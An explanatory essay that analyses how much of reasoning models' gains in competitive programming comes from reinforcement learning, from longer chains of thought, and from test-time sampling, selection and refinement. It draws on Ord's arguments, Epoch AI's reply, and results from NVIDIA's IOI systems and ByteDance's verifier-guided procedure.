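Of the total gain of 19.6 points, 15.1 appear with thinking off. As with Ho and Berg's estimate, some of those 15.1 points may come from longer visible answers. Thinking roughly doubled the cost and added 4.5 points, or about 4.3 points per doubling. If 3.5 Sonnet wrote half as many tokens as 3.7 Sonnet did with thinking off, which is at the low end of the difference Ho and Berg observed on other benchmarks, 3.7 Sonnet would score about 56% at 3.5 Sonnet's length. The RL boost would then be 11 points, and longer output, including thinking, would account for the other 9. If 3.5 Sonnet wrote a third as many tokens, the RL boost would be 8 points and longer output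 would account for 11.

So longer thinking accounts for roughly half of the gain on this coding benchmark, compared with 82% and 92% on Ord's two mathematics benchmarks. The estimate is rough because it uses cost in place of tokens, draws a trend through only two points, and takes the base model's score from a different run. If 3.5 Sonnet had been run under the same conditions as 3.7 Sonnet and scored six points higher, the RL boost would fall to about 5 points, and longer thinking would account for nearly two thirds of the gain. As in Ord's calculation, the RL boost also includes the effect of anything else Anthropic changed between the two models.

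Researchers who train their own models can count tokens directly. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 contest problems and tested it on 456 others from contests such as the IOI and ICPC. As training went on, the model wrote longer chains of thought, and its accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of their average length. Ord's account predicts this pattern. However, the longer chains came from later checkpoints, which had also had more training, so the trend alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from longer thinking.

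A comparison between two of their runs does hold length fixed. One model went straight into reinforcement learning on writing programs, while the other first learned by reinforcement learning to judge whether a given program was correct, using about 160,000 candidate solutions. When both averaged around 70,000 tokens per problem, the first solved about 33% of the test problems and the second about 38%. That five-point gain came from training, without any extra thinking. Since both models had already learned to reason at length, the result doesn't show how much of the much larger gain over the base model came from training and how much from longer thinking.

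Training can also improve a coding model while making it think less. *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (2025) describes a model trained under a strict limit on thinking tokens. With the limit lifted, the model used 37.4% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench than before training and scored about the same or slightly better. By Ord's method, training would account for more than all of any improvement, because the shorter thinking would be expected to lower the score. The starting model already wrote long chains of thought, and some of that thinking was evidently unnecessary.

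Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, switched off thinking in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on outputs from the stronger R1. They filled its thinking block with one sentence saying that it had finished thinking, so it went straight to the solution. On LiveCodeBench it still did much better than the ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size. But skipping the thinking block barely reduced the number of tokens it wrote on this benchmark, whereas on others the count fell by half or more. The reasoning had probably moved into the answer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of training on coding performance. DeepSeek's fine-tuning was also supervised, with no reinforcement learning.

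Outside researchers have even less information when they test commercial models. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) reports a test of Claude 4 Sonnet on part of SWE-bench Verified with thinking budgets of 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Returns diminished beyond 16,000. The researchers couldn't plot the score against the actual length of the thinking, because the budget controls it only loosely and Claude returns a summary of its reasoning.

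### Why the split has no single answer

Even perfect data would leave a problem with the attribution. Imagine a base model that can't make use of a long chain of thought. If someone forces it to keep writing, it repeats itself or wanders off, and its score stays the same. Reinforcement learning makes it slightly better at short answers and much better at long ones:

| | Short chain of thought | Long chain of thought |
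|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 20% |
| After reinforcement learning | 26% | 60% |

The total gain is 40 points. Ord's method changes the training first, which adds 6 points, and then the length of the chain of thought, which adds 34, so longer thinking gets 85% of the credit. If we change the length first, it adds nothing and the training then adds all 40 points, so reinforcement learning gets 100% of the credit. Both calculations are correct, but they differ in which change they credit with the 34 points that appear only when the model has both the training and the longer chain of thought.

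Averaging over the two orders would give 23 points to training and 17 to thinking. This is a reasonable convention for dividing credit, but it adds no new information about the model.

The score in the top right of the table determines how much the order matters. If the base model reached 40% with a long chain of thought, longer thinking would add 20 points without any further training, which would strengthen the case for giving it much of the credit. Ord had no long-chain score for 3.5 Sonnet, since nobody had made it write 30 times as much and measured the result. He writes that reinforcement learning "unlocked" the use of longer chains, which suggests he would expect the base model to gain little from them.

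This makes his result better evidence that users must pay for longer outputs than that the extra length causes the gains. On his benchmarks, 3.7 Sonnet loses most of its improvement over its predecessor when held to the predecessor's output length, but it might also lose most of that improvement if it were trained without the reinforcement learning.

The RL boost also depends on the token budget at which researchers compare the models. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports a model's scores on AIME problems before and after reinforcement learning that limited each attempt to about 4,000 tokens. Training raised the score from 0% to 17% at the smallest test budget and from 8% to 44% at a somewhat larger one, but lowered it from 78% to 48% at the largest.

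*GlyphBench* (2026) compares versions of a model trained with different reinforcement learning on a set of reasoning tasks. The version trained on mathematics scored highest with limits of 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, but a version trained on the GlyphBench environments scored highest at 32,000.

Some of these reversals happen because a strict limit cuts models off. In *The Coupling Tax* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model limited to 512 tokens solved 95.5% of a set of school mathematics problems with thinking off and 18.4% with it on. More than 99% of the responses with thinking ran out of tokens before they finished. A model that learns to finish within the limit can gain a lot on such a test without reasoning any better. Ord avoided the worst of this problem by comparing how many tokens the models actually produced, rather than giving them equal limits.

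### The two panels of the o1 chart

The attribution argument covers only the step from a base model to an early reasoning model, so it doesn't show what developers gain by adding more reinforcement learning after that. For this, Ord turned to a chart in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1. Its two panels plot o1's pass@1 accuracy on AIME against compute on a logarithmic axis, with RL compute on the left and test-time compute on the right. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord judged that each spans a factor of almost exactly 100.

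In the right panel, 100 times more test-time compute raises o1's score from about 20% to about 80%. In the left panel, 100 times more RL compute raises it from about 33% to about 66%. That is 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase in test-time compute, and 16 or 17 for each tenfold increase in RL compute.

Ord treats the slope for training as half the slope for thinking. Twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute are then needed for the same improvement. More generally, if $b_{\text{test}}$ and $b_{\text{RL}}$ are the points gained per tenfold increase, then multiplying RL compute by $R$ matches multiplying test-time compute by $T$ when

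$$b_{\text{RL}}\log_{10}R = b_{\text{test}}\log_{10}T, \quad\text{so}\quad R = T^{\,b_{\text{test}}/b_{\text{RL}}}$$

With a ratio of 2, $R$ is the square of $T$. Matching the gain from 100 times more thinking takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, and matching the gain from 3 times more thinking takes about 10 times more. The rounded percentages above give a ratio closer to 1.8, which would lower the 10,000 to about 4,300.

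Ord checked the rule against three other charts from OpenAI. One, from the launch video for o3, shows accuracy on another version of AIME during the training of o1 and o3. Accuracy rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. This is 15 or 16 points per tenfold increase, close to the slope in the original chart.

Another chart compares o1 and o3 at several levels of thinking. o3 had about ten times as much RL compute, so by the rule, o1 should need about three times as many tokens to match it, and Ord found that it does. In its o3 announcement, OpenAI (2025) wrote that it had increased both RL compute and inference-time reasoning by another factor of ten, so o3's best scores reflect both. It also reported that o3 outperformed o1 at equal latency and cost, so training did improve the model at a fixed level of thinking.

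Only the last check includes coding. On SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same score. Ord points out that this would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL compute as o3. But he gives no independent figure for GPT-5's training, so the comparison can't confirm the rule. Reinforcement learning is more efficient than he estimates if the true increase was smaller, and less efficient if a better base model accounts for some of the savings.

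The o1 chart covers only mathematics, and OpenAI's announcement has no similar chart for Codeforces ratings. But OpenAI says there that it ran o1 at its maximum test-time compute setting unless otherwise specified, so some of the 415-point rating gap between o1-preview and o1 may come from longer thinking.

The slope may be shallower because rollouts get longer as training goes on, so each training step takes more compute than the last. If rollout length grows in proportion to the number of steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, and 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many steps. If accuracy also rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, the longer rollouts halve the slope on a chart of accuracy against compute. Real training needn't follow this simple model, but long rollouts do take a lot of compute. When Zhang and colleagues' coding model averaged about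 100,000 tokens per response, a single training step took around four hours on 256 GPUs.

### How much weight the slopes can bear

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord's second essay, which contains the slope argument. Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, and that adding test-time compute is often more efficient than adding RL compute when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer. It is much less confident about the figure of 10,000, because Ord estimated the slopes from a small number of points on axes without numbers, and such trends often depend on details that OpenAI hasn't published.

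Small errors in the slopes matter because their ratio is an exponent. With a ratio of 2, matching the gain from 100 times more thinking takes 10,000 times more RL compute. With a ratio of 1.5 it takes 1,000 times more, and with equal slopes it takes 100 times more.

Better training methods could change the ratio by this much. Epoch AI points to ScaleRL, the training recipe from Khatri and colleagues' study. ScaleRL's slope was more than twice that of GRPO on comparable benchmarks, though at far lower compute than o1 or o3 used. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient in 2024, when it was still a small part of total training cost. Developers have since had the motive and time to find better methods and training problems.

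Some evidence from coding supports this. Zhang and colleagues at first gave no reward to any program whose response exceeded 90,000 tokens, even if it was correct. They then drew the limit at random between 60,000 and 90,000 tokens, which gives a correct response of 75,000 tokens an even chance of earning the reward. This small change made accuracy rise more steeply with the length of the chain of thought. They measured the slope against tokens rather than RL compute, so it can't replace Ord's estimate, but it shows how sensitive these slopes are to the training recipe.

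Newer models also need fewer tokens for the same result. According to Epoch AI, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million for the same score. Longer thinking does not easily explain such a large drop in tokens. Reinforcement learning is one possible cause, but GPT-5.2 may also be larger or have better pretraining.

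An exchange rate between training and thinking also assumes that enough of either would reach the same score. Ord's straight lines describe the middle of what he takes to be S-shaped curves, and he notes that some models level off below 80% however long they think. Suppose that one model levels off at 50% on a benchmark, and that further reinforcement learning raises this limit to 70%. A user who needs a score below 50% can use either the newer model or more thinking from the older one. Only the newer model can reach 60%, no matter how long the older one thinks, so a figure such as 10,000 has no meaning at that score.

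Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning has had this effect in practice. For example, it says earlier models couldn't complete many of the tasks that the evaluation group METR uses to test AI agents, no matter how much test-time compute they used. This is a strong objection to the exchange rate, but much of Ord's position still holds. The newly solvable tasks tend to require many steps, so the user still has to pay for a long output as well as a better-trained model.

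Reinforcement learning also does not always raise the level at which the gains from longer thinking flatten. In *Budget Internalization*, training with a token limit improved short reasoning but worsened long reasoning. The AIME score levelled off at 48% after training with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and at 54% with a limit of about 8,000, while the original model reached 78% with enough thinking.

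Zhang and colleagues got a different result when they trained a coding model with a much higher limit on thinking, 90,000 tokens. The run without practice at judging programs levelled off at about 33%, while the run with that practice reached 38% and continued to improve when they raised the limit to 120,000.

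## The case for sampling, testing and refining many programs

A longer chain of thought uses extra compute on a single attempt. Developers can also build a procedure around the model that generates many programs, tests a few, and uses the results to write better ones. The argument for such procedures is that they account for much of the gain in coding performance. They worked before reasoning models existed, and they still add a lot to models that already think at length. The most informative recent evidence is a September 2026 study by Ginsburg and four colleagues at NVIDIA, who measured their contest system's performance after each stage of training and each round of testing.

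### Mass sampling before reasoning models

DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote programs without a chain of thought, so it used test-time compute mainly to write more of them. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe generating up to a million samples per problem. To make the samples more varied, they requested half in Python and half in C++, and added random topic tags and difficulty ratings to the problem statement.

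The system then ran every program on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99% of the programs. For roughly one problem in ten, no program passed. For others, thousands passed, so a separate model wrote more test inputs and the system grouped programs that produced the same outputs. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a limit of ten.

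The best version of AlphaCode solved 21.0% of a validation set with 1,000 samples per problem, 26.2% with 10,000, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. On simulated Codeforces contests, AlphaCode earned an estimated rating of 1238. OpenAI later reported 1258 for o1-preview, though the contests and methods differed too much for a close comparison.

Li and colleagues also found that larger models gained more from each tenfold increase in samples. Because the trend is log-linear, this steeper slope lets a better model match a weaker one with far fewer samples. Sampling therefore could not fully replace a better model, even in the system that relied on sampling most.

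Two years later, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, studied repeated sampling across a range of models and tasks. A small model, Gemma-2B, solved 0.02% of a set of contest problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000, if a perfect judge picked out the correct programs. For most models and tasks, coverage $c$ followed a simple curve in the number of samples $k$:

$$c \approx \exp(a k^b)$$

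Here $a$ and $b$ are negative constants fitted to the data. Such a curve through the two Gemma figures gives about 0.9% at 100 samples, so the first hundredfold increase in samples adds less than one percentage point and the next adds about six. The method needs a model with some chance of success. The Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 attempts.

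On SWE-bench Lite, a subset of the repository benchmark, coverage for a DeepSeek coding model rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

These SWE-bench figures for repeated attempts are based on a perfect judge choosing among them. On mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4% between 100 and 10,000 samples. But when the system had to choose an answer by majority vote or with a trained scoring model, the largest improvement in accuracy over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

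### Choosing 50 programs from thousands

Later contest systems focused heavily on selecting which programs to submit. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) applied a method called GenCluster to gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model whose weights anyone can download. Like OpenAI's o1-ioi, GenCluster samples thousands of programs for each subtask and clusters them by their outputs on generated inputs. It then runs a tournament in which one program from each cluster has ten matches against programs from other clusters, and the model judges which program in each match looks better. The system submits programs from the clusters with the most wins.

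With 5,000 candidates per subtask and the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, the choice of selection method had a large effect on the 2025 IOI score:

| Selection method | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Longest chain of thought | 277 |
| Largest clusters first | 300 |
| Random choice | 300 |
| Tournament between randomly chosen programs from each cluster | 406 |
| Tournament between the longest-thinking programs from each cluster | 447 |

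The gold threshold was 438.3. AlphaCode's rule of starting with the largest clusters did no better than chance here. Samadi's team attributes this to the difficulty of the problems, since many of a model's programs can share the same mistake when it rarely finds a correct solution.

With gpt-oss-120b, choosing the program with the longest chain of thought scored lower than choosing at random. This result is more surprising, because OpenAI used a similar rule to choose o3's submissions. Length did help to choose a representative within each cluster, so it may be useful for comparing programs that behave alike but of little use for comparing programs that behave differently. The best rule also depends on the model. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) found that, on mathematics and science questions, gpt-oss-120b's longer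 chains were more often correct on hard problems and less often correct on easy ones, while DeepSeek-R1's shorter chains were more often correct on both.

Once the system could select from the pool, enlarging it from 50 to 5,000 candidates per subtask raised the score from 332 to 447. But the gap between the submitted score and the best score in the pool also grew, so selection remained a bottleneck. The method also takes a lot of compute. Generating the candidates took about 7.3 billion tokens, and the tournament took as many again.

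Other systems feed the official scores back to the model between submissions. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model with 14 billion parameters that generated 20 programs per round, submitted one, and used the result in the next round, for up to 50 rounds, or 1,000 programs, per problem. The model scored 343 on the same contest, enough for a silver medal.

### One round of GenCorrect

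GenCorrect, the procedure in Ginsburg's study, uses fewer, larger rounds. In the first round, the model receives only the problem statement and an instruction to focus on one subtask of its choice. It writes up to 200 candidate programs, and the system discards those that don't compile or are obviously incomplete.

The system next picks ten programs that differ from one another. It compares their text, by counting the short runs of code they share, and doesn't run them on generated tests as GenCluster does. It starts with a program that looks complete, then repeatedly adds the candidate that is least like anything already in the chosen set $C$:

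$$c_{\text{next}} = \arg\max_{c \notin C}\; \min_{z \in C}\,\bigl[1 - \text{sim}(c, z)\bigr]$$

The inner part of the formula computes the distance from each remaining candidate $c$ to the nearest chosen program $z$, and the outer part selects the candidate with the greatest distance. Once it has ten centres, the system assigns every other candidate to the most similar centre and submits the most complete-looking program from each group. This step is meant to spread the ten submissions over different approaches, and it does not measure whether a program is correct.

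The contest server returns a score for each subtask, and the system records the best score so far on each. Suppose a problem has subtasks worth 20, 30 and 50 points. If one submission earns the 20, another earns the 30, and none earns the 50, the record is 20, 30 and 0. In the next round, the system gives the model this record and up to four earlier programs with their scores. It chooses the strongest program so far and others that come closest to filling the gaps.

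In the new round, the model is prompted to pick one subtask that still has points available. It may borrow from the earlier programs or ignore them. A new program that solves only the 50-point subtask would complete the problem, because the IOI keeps a contestant's best result on each subtask. Five rounds of ten submissions use up the limit of 50.

### What each stage added

Ginsburg's team tested the procedure with two models. Nano-CC has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Ultra-CC has 550 billion and uses 55 billion. The team trained both to imitate reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 1.2 million traces for Nano-CC, which went through them three times, and about 478,000 for Ultra-CC, which went through them once. Only Nano-CC then had reinforcement learning on contest problems. Their scores on the 2025 IOI problems, out of 600, were as follows:

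| Stage | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, one attempt per problem | 130 | 273 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | Not used |
| After the first GenCorrect round | 361 | 344 |
| After the fifth GenCorrect round | 468 | 502 |

GenCorrect added 177 points to Nano-CC, more than both training stages together, and 198 points to Ultra-CC. Its first round uses no scores from earlier submissions, so Nano-CC's 70-point gain there comes from sampling and selection alone. The four rounds that used feedback added the remaining 108 points. Ultra-CC started the rounds behind the smaller model and finished 34 points ahead, which suggests that a stronger model benefits more from the procedure.

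The order in which we count the stages could affect this split, as it does when dividing credit between training and longer thinking. Here, though, the study has scores for all four combinations of training and sampling. The right-hand column takes the best official result on each subtask from 200 attempts, with no limit on submissions:

| | One attempt | Best of 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Nano before contest training | 130 | 272 |
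| Nano-CC after contest training | 291 | 461 |

Sampling adds 142 points before the training and 170 after it. Training adds 161 points with one attempt and 189 with 200. Sampling therefore accounts for 43% of the total gain if it is counted first and 51% if it is counted second, and the two contributions are nearly independent. This is good evidence that sampling matters as much as training on this contest, at least when the official tests select the best programs.

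Even when a perfect judge picked the best of its two hundred attempts, the starting model scored lower than the trained model did with a single attempt. This is also good evidence that sampling can't replace the training.

GenCorrect scores 468 points with only 50 submissions per problem, though it generates up to 1,000 programs to do so. Nano-CC gets a similar score, 461, from 200 attempts with unlimited submissions. Training may also have increased GenCorrect's gain from the rounds, because the traces included examples of DeepSeek-V4-Flash improving an earlier solution.

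### Why reinforcement learning added only 11 points

Reinforcement learning raised Nano-CC's score on one attempt from 280 to 291 and the share of 2025 ICPC problems it solved from 47.3% to 51.0%. Ginsburg's team suggests that the gains were small partly because fine-tuning had already made the model strong. The team also suggests that rewards were too sparse. A rollout could run to about 255,000 tokens but earned a single reward at the end, so the update couldn't favor the steps that had helped over those that hadn't.

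The model also learned nothing from many groups of 16 rollouts, because all 16 passed or all 16 failed. All 16 fail in 72% of groups when the model solves a problem 2% of the time, and all 16 pass just as often when it solves a problem 98% of the time.

The team's other runs suggest that the strong starting point explains only part of the result. Without any fine-tuning, the original Nano model gained about 19 points in 30 steps of reinforcement learning, while the fully fine-tuned model gained about 12. The original model started much weaker and had far more room to improve, but it gained only about seven points more, perhaps because a weak model more often fails every attempt in a group.

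The run was also small. The final model came from 39 steps of 1,024 rollouts each, or about 40,000 rollouts. That is less than 1% of the number used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, although the rollouts in this run could be about four times as long. The team chose the step-39 checkpoint because it scored best on held-out problems, so continuing the run might not have helped, but a larger run with more problems might have. The researchers limit their conclusion to their training budget, and they didn't try reinforcement learning on Ultra-CC because they couldn't afford it.

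*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), from another NVIDIA project, reports a similarly modest gain. Further reinforcement learning on 3,500 contest problems raised a specialist coding model's LiveCodeBench score by 2.4 percentage points, after the model had already learned from DeepSeek-V4's traces. Late reinforcement learning on a well-taught model seems to add little on these benchmarks, but this doesn't show that reinforcement learning adds little in general.

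### The 2026 Olympiad

NVIDIA adapted Ultra-CC for the 2026 IOI and ran it during the contest, without internet access and before the problems became public. It scored 535.4 points, above the best human score of 498.27, by Xu Qiwen of China, according to People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The system wasn't an official entrant and the IOI didn't supervise the run, so its score isn't in the rankings.

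In preparing for the contest, the team traded some of the quality of each attempt for quantity. It stored the model's weights at lower precision, which let each GPU produce 3.7 times as many tokens per second but cut the score on one attempt at the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8%, a loss of about 40 contest points. The system also generated 1,000 programs per problem in the last round instead of 200, and ranked them by running them on generated inputs. It used 760 GPUs at its peak, so the contest was equal in time and submissions but not in computing resources.

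These changes to the procedure may not have mattered much. After the contest, the team ran the standard five-round procedure five times on the same problems. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with an average of 521.7. The live score falls inside that range, so its 14-point advantage over the average could be luck. A typical run would still have beaten every human contestant, though the weakest would have finished just behind Xu.

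Changing the training data made a clearer difference. For the live system, the team replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash's traces with traces from GLM-5.2, a stronger model on these problems. At full precision, this raised Ultra-CC's single-attempt score in the 2025 contest from 304 to about 356.

### Reinforcement learning inherited through the traces

Supervised fine-tuning added 150 points to Nano's score and reinforcement learning added 11. But the fine-tuning taught Nano to imitate a DeepSeek reasoning model, so some of those 150 points may come from reinforcement learning that DeepSeek had already done.

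DeepSeek's own account, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), supports this. The company first used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train specialist models for different subjects, including coding, and then merged more than ten of them into one model. During the merge, the combined model writes its own answers, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. NVIDIA's fine-tuning then passed the resulting behaviour on again through written traces.

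Single-attempt scores on the 2025 IOI fit this account. All of them come from Ginsburg's tests. The table adds Nemotron-Cascade 2, another NVIDIA model of Nano's size, which learned contest programming from gpt-oss-120b's traces according to *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026):

| Model | Teacher | Model's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | gpt-oss-120b | 37.2% | 40.7% |
| Nano-CC, before reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 46.7% | 55.3% |
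| Ultra-CC | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.7% | 55.3% |
| Ultra-CC for the 2026 contest | GLM-5.2 | 59.4% | 66.0% |

Each model scores three to nine percentage points below its teacher, even though Ultra-CC is far larger than Nano-CC, and Nemotron-Cascade 2 had its own stage of reinforcement learning on code. A fine-tuned model can outscore its teacher, as both Nano-CC and Ultra-CC did against DeepSeek-V4-Flash on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of olympiad-level problems. But on the IOI, the score after fine-tuning seems to depend heavily on how good the teacher was.

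The starting models had also undergone reinforcement learning before this study. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) presents Nano as NVIDIA's first attempt to scale up reinforcement learning after pretraining, and *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) lists competitive coding among the training tasks. Nano's 130 points therefore include some benefit from reinforcement learning on code. The same is true of Ultra-CC, which had no reinforcement learning in this study but started from a checkpoint that NVIDIA calls an "RLVR-teacher" (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards).

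The study shows that once a strong reasoning model exists, training a smaller model to imitate it improves the smaller model much more than a short run of reinforcement learning does. It doesn't show that a developer can do without reinforcement learning. These results can't establish how many of the 150 points come from the teacher's reinforcement learning, because much of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's ability also comes from its pretraining. A useful test would be to fine-tune the same Nano model on correct solutions from a teacher trained without reinforcement learning.

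This objection doesn't apply in the same way to the 177 points from GenCorrect. However the model was trained, GenCorrect raised its score from 291 to 468 without changing its weights.

### Official scores as information

GenCorrect's gain has a different weakness. Its later rounds use scores from the contest's hidden tests, so they add information as well as compute. If the parts of a problem score 20, 30 and 0, for example, the model can see which parts it has solved, which it might never work out by thinking for longer. Human contestants see their scores too, so the comparison with them is fair in this respect, but a programmer outside a contest usually has no official grader.

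*Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that the model scored much lower on the 2025 IOI problems when it chose its own best program than when programs were chosen by their real results. The problems were hard enough that the model often couldn't recognise its best work.

GenCluster achieves large gains with much less feedback. It uses official scores to decide when a subtask is finished, but never shows them to the model. In Ginsburg's tests, GenCluster raised gpt-oss-120b's score from about 244 with one attempt per problem to 447, a gain similar to Ultra-CC's from GenCorrect. But GenCluster generated 5,000 programs for each of 39 subtasks, or 195,000 in all, while GenCorrect generated at most 6,000. Feedback probably accounts for much of that difference, though GenCorrect also needs fewer programs because it gives the model all the subtasks at once, and the underlying models differ.

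The ICPC provides another test of GenCorrect, because its judges report only whether a program passes. With one attempt per problem, Nano-CC solves about 6.1 of the 12 problems from the 2025 World Finals on average. The first GenCorrect round raises this to 8.6, and the next four raise it only to 9.4, with little improvement after the third. Ultra-CC goes from about 6.9 to 9.0 in the first round, reaches 9.6 in the second, and then stops improving. Unlike on the IOI, most of the gain on the ICPC therefore comes before the model has seen any feedback.

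Ginsburg's team suggests that a bare pass or fail gives the model too little information. That is plausible, since a nearly correct program gets the same result as a hopeless one. But the contest itself may also explain some of the plateau. Only about three problems remained by the second round, presumably the hardest, and even detailed scores might not have helped with those.

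## The case for scaling training and thinking together

In Ginsburg's tests, combining contest training with sampling gave a slightly larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. Economists call such resources complements, because more of one raises the return on the other. On the fourth view, this effect could be much larger if developers trained models for the way people will use them. For example, they should train a model to revise if it will revise its programs for sixteen rounds, and train a model with three effort settings at all three.

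Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance Seed make the most detailed case, based on the contest-programming model they trained. They plot training and test-time methods on one axis, the average number of reasoning tokens per problem. Reinforcement learning (RL) raises that average from about 20,000 to about 60,000, and a test-time procedure raises it further to 7.6 million. The axis leaves out the compute used for training, so the chart can't show how much RL compute would match the benefit of a given amount of thinking.

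### Two ways to improve the training curve

Zhang's team treats the log-linear trend between response length and accuracy during training as a pattern in its own set-up, not a general law. The team still finds the trend useful for comparing training recipes. The researchers can fit a line to the early checkpoints and see, before the run finishes, whether a change to the recipe raises the starting point or steepens the slope.

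To steepen the slope, they replaced the fixed limit on response length with a random one, a method they call randomised clipping. Under the fixed limit of 90,000 tokens, the model had no reason to shorten a correct answer of 89,000, although a little more text would have made it worthless. If the limit is instead equally likely to fall anywhere between $a$ and $b$ tokens, the expected reward for a response of $\ell$ tokens is

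$$R = s \times \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{b-\ell}{b-a}\right)\right)$$

Here $s$ is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. A correct answer earns the full reward up to $a$ tokens and nothing beyond $b$, and its average reward falls linearly in between. With $a$ at 60,000 and $b$ at 90,000, a correct answer of 70,000 tokens earns two thirds of a point on average, and one of 85,000 earns a sixth. Length affects the reward only for correct answers, because a wrong one earns 0 at any length. On hard problems, where a model rarely succeeds, a penalty on every token could teach it to give up early, because a short failure would score higher than a long one.

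Randomised clipping gave higher accuracy at the same number of tokens. Some of the steeper slope may come from trimming wasted text, since making answers shorter while keeping them correct moves the point to the left on the chart. Shorter answers still save the user money, because the user pays for the tokens.

To raise the starting point, Zhang's team first used reinforcement learning to teach the model to judge programs. Given a problem and a candidate solution, the model traced the code, tried edge cases, looked for a counterexample, and then judged the solution correct or incorrect. It received a reward of 1 if its verdict matched the test results. By the end of this stage, a typical judgment took about 10,000 tokens.

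Learning to judge programs also made the model better at writing them. Before any reinforcement learning, the model solved about 20% of the test problems in a single attempt. After learning only to judge, it solved about 26%. After the team then trained it to write programs, it was still about five points ahead of the model trained without this warm-up. But the warm-up needs extra RL compute, and it used programs that earlier training runs had generated. The study compares the two models at equal response lengths, not at equal training compute.

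The verifier still made many mistakes. It accepted about 96% of correct programs throughout training, while the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 78% to 89%. Its overall accuracy was also about 89%. Together, these figures imply that roughly 70% of the programs it judged were correct and that it accepted about a quarter of the wrong ones. That error rate is a bigger problem on hard problems, where few candidates are correct. If only 5 of 100 candidate programs are correct, the verifier will accept nearly all 5, along with about 25 of the 95 wrong ones.

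### The limit on longer answers

The compute needed to keep training the model to write longer answers grew too fast. In a standard transformer, each new token attends to every earlier one, so doubling the length of a response quadruples the attention computation. At an average of 100,000 tokens per response, each four-hour training step used roughly 1,000 GPU hours. A hundred such steps would use about as many GPU hours as all of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, though on older chips.

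A larger budget raises this limit. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a reinforcement learning run on about 10,500 much newer GPUs. The run generated more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks, and performance was still improving as RL compute increased. But for any model that uses full attention, the compute needed for attention still grows quadratically with sequence length.

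Zhang's team reduced attention computation by dividing the work into shorter pieces. Eight separate responses of 60,000 tokens need about an eighth of the attention computation of one response of 480,000. This helps only if the pieces pass on useful information without all their text.

### Generate, verify, refine and rank

The test-time procedure runs up to 16 independent threads on each problem. In each thread, the model writes a program with a short explanation, then judges that program eight times in separate calls. If all eight verdicts are favorable, the thread stops.

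Suppose that two of the eight verdicts are unfavorable. The system picks one of them at random, gives it to the model with the problem and the program, and asks for a corrected version. The prompt includes the verdict's brief reasons, such as an input on which the program fails, but not the thousands of tokens of thought that produced them. It also includes a warning that the criticism may be mistaken. The model writes a new program, judges it eight times, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds.

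Once every thread has finished, the system ranks the programs from all rounds by number of favorable verdicts and submits the top one. If two programs tie, it chooses the one from the earlier round, because a false criticism can lead the model to break a correct program.

Unlike GenCorrect, this procedure doesn't use scores from the official tests or run the programs. The improvement therefore can't come from new information about the problem. The test suites contributed only earlier, when their results were used to train the model to judge programs. Training can thus make test-time compute more valuable. Early experiments by the same team suggest that adding unit tests to the procedure would improve it further.

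The results for the model that Zhang's team trained on the whole procedure were as follows:

| Method | Tokens per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 60,000 | 34% |
| Several independent answers, ranked by verdicts | 160,000 | 45% |
| One thread with repeated refinement | 160,000 | 49% |
| One thread with up to 16 rounds | 500,000 | 55% |
| 16 threads with up to 16 rounds each | 7.6 million | 61% |

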